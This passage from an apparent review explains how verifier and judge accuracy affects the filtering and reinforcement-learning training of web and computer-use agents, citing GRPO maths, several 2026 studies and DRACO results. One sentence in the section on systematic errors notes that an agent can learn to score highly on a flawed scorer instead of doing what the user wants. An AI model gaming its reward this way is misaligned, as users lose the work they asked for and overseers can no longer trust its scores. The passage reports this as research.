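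The filter can also measure how well the agent acted instead of whether it reached the user's goal. For tasks on live websites, *Fara-1.5* (2026) accepts runs with a process score of at least 0.8 from the Universal Verifier. Separate checks reject inefficient runs and those in which the agent should have consulted the user first. An agent can therefore learn from a run in which it acted well but met a login page. However, the process score also admits many runs with poor outcomes. Of GPT-5's WebTailBench runs that passed on process, at least 37% failed on outcome.

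### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, a scorer rewards the attempts, and the training procedure makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The scorer thus defines the agent's goal. A common procedure, GRPO, compares several runs of the same task. If run i receives reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for that group of runs. The procedure reinforces runs with a positive advantage and discourages the others.

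Suppose one of four runs succeeds. With correct scoring, the successful run has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed run has −0.58. If the scorer misses the success, all four rewards are zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. If it also wrongly accepts one of the failures, that failure gets 1.73 and the true success gets −0.58, so training reinforces the failed run and discourages the successful one.

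Missed successes are especially harmful early in training, when few runs succeed. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small model attempted several long-horizon tasks, 96.5% of its sample runs failed and 85.6% of the groups of runs contained no success. False positives also do harm in those groups. If four runs all fail and the judge's errors are independent, the WebVoyager judge would accept some but not all of them 87% of the time, and the agent would learn from meaningless differences in score. With the Universal Verifier, this would happen about 4% of the time.

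*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses noisy rewards mathematically and finds that the direction of learning depends on r − f, the same quantity that shrinks the gap between two agents. If r − f is positive, errors mainly slow learning. If it is zero, the agent does not improve, and if it is negative, wrong answers become more common. By this analysis, an agent could still learn from either the Universal Verifier or, more slowly, the WebVoyager judge.

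Experiments with coding tasks partly support this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied tests that accept some faulty programs but still favour correct ones on average. Training did not increase the share of wrongly accepted programs in any of the three model families, although the undeserved rewards were concentrated on certain tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) goes further and argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but its evidence comes from written responses that a model scores against a rubric, not from web agents.

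Systematic errors can be more harmful than these averages suggest. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added consistent errors to an otherwise correct verifier. Depending on the error, training slowed, plateaued at a lower level of performance or collapsed. The error rates at the start of training could not alone explain which outcome occurred. An agent can also learn to get high scores from a flawed scorer instead of doing what the user wants.

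Combining programmed checks with a language model can reduce scoring errors. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 450 labelled runs in simulated phone apps. Its scorer compares the agent's changes with a reference solution and uses a language model only for flexible content such as message text. It had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.53 and 0.83 for a language model alone, but someone has to write a reference solution for every task.

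### Which judge trains the better agent?

Few studies report both a judge's agreement with people and the results of training with it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of scorers for robots, warns that the first may not predict the second, because training changes the agent's behaviour. A judge that was accurate on the original runs may be less accurate on the new ones.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* reports training a computer-use agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, several times on about 6,000 generated tasks, changing only the judge. Before this training, the agent succeeded on 22.4% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, and it improved with every judge. The paper's own judge, which can inspect files and settings, raised the success rate to 34.3%, 3.8 points higher than with the next-best judge.

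Some judges probably trained weaker agents mainly because they missed more successful runs. On human-labeled runs from the untrained agent, the three judges that trained the weakest agents accepted only 53% to 56% of successes. Two judges that saw more screenshots accepted 77% to 79% and trained better agents. All five had similar false positive rates, between about 7% and 11%.

By contrast, *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that false positives are particularly harmful in reinforcement learning because they reinforce incorrect behaviour. It recommends giving up a little recall for better precision, but only when recall is already high. A judge that misses almost half of the successes has too little recall for this advice to apply, so the two findings are compatible.

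In a smaller experiment, described in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent with four different judges. The experiment shows no clear link between the judges' accuracy and the training results. The accuracy figures come from a separate set of 1,409 runs, where every judge used Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Judge | Accuracy | Agent's success rate after training |
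|---|---|---|
| AdaptRubric | 84.0% | 23.93% |
| ZeroGUI | 83.3% | 22.22% |
| DigiRL | 78.7% | 23.08% |
| OS-Themis | 78.7% | 22.22% |

The agent's success rate before training was 19.70%. The benchmark appears to have 117 tasks, so the four trained agents' scores differ by at most two tasks, too few to rank the judges.

### Training without a success signal

DRACO, a method that Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, describe, trains agents without ever telling them whether they completed a task. GPT-5.4 writes criteria from the request and from six runs of the same task, and drops any criterion that no run failed. It then marks each run as passing or failing the criteria that apply. With P passes and F failures, the reward is

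R = (P − F) / (P + F),

so a run that passes six criteria and fails two receives 0.5. The judge also names the steps responsible for each verdict, and the training procedure concentrates credit or blame on those steps.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The table shows the model's success rate on 168 other tasks, measured by AppWorld's own tests.

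| Reward during training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% |
| Random reward | 74.0% |
| DRACO, with the agent's own model as a simple judge | 79.3% |
| AppWorld's tests | 80.0% |
| DRACO, with the agent's own model reasoning and scoring three times | 81.1% |
| Fixed criteria judged by GPT-5.4, without credit for single steps | 81.1% |
| DRACO, with GPT-5.4 as the judge | 85.3% |

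DRACO raised the success rate by 15.9 points and did better than training on the actual test results. DRACO gives feedback on individual steps, whereas the tests give one verdict for a whole run, so its better result doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 judges success more accurately than the tests do. With fixed criteria and no credit for single steps, its result was close to that of training on the tests.

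The size of the gain is uncertain. The untrained model's score varied between evaluations, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and even random rewards appeared to help. Gandhi and colleagues also did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

Replacing GPT-5.4 with a more lenient judge reduced the gain but did not eliminate it. When the agent's own model acted as the simple judge, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of individual criteria, but passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed. The agent trained with this judge still completed 79.3% of the tasks, almost as many as the agent trained on AppWorld's tests.
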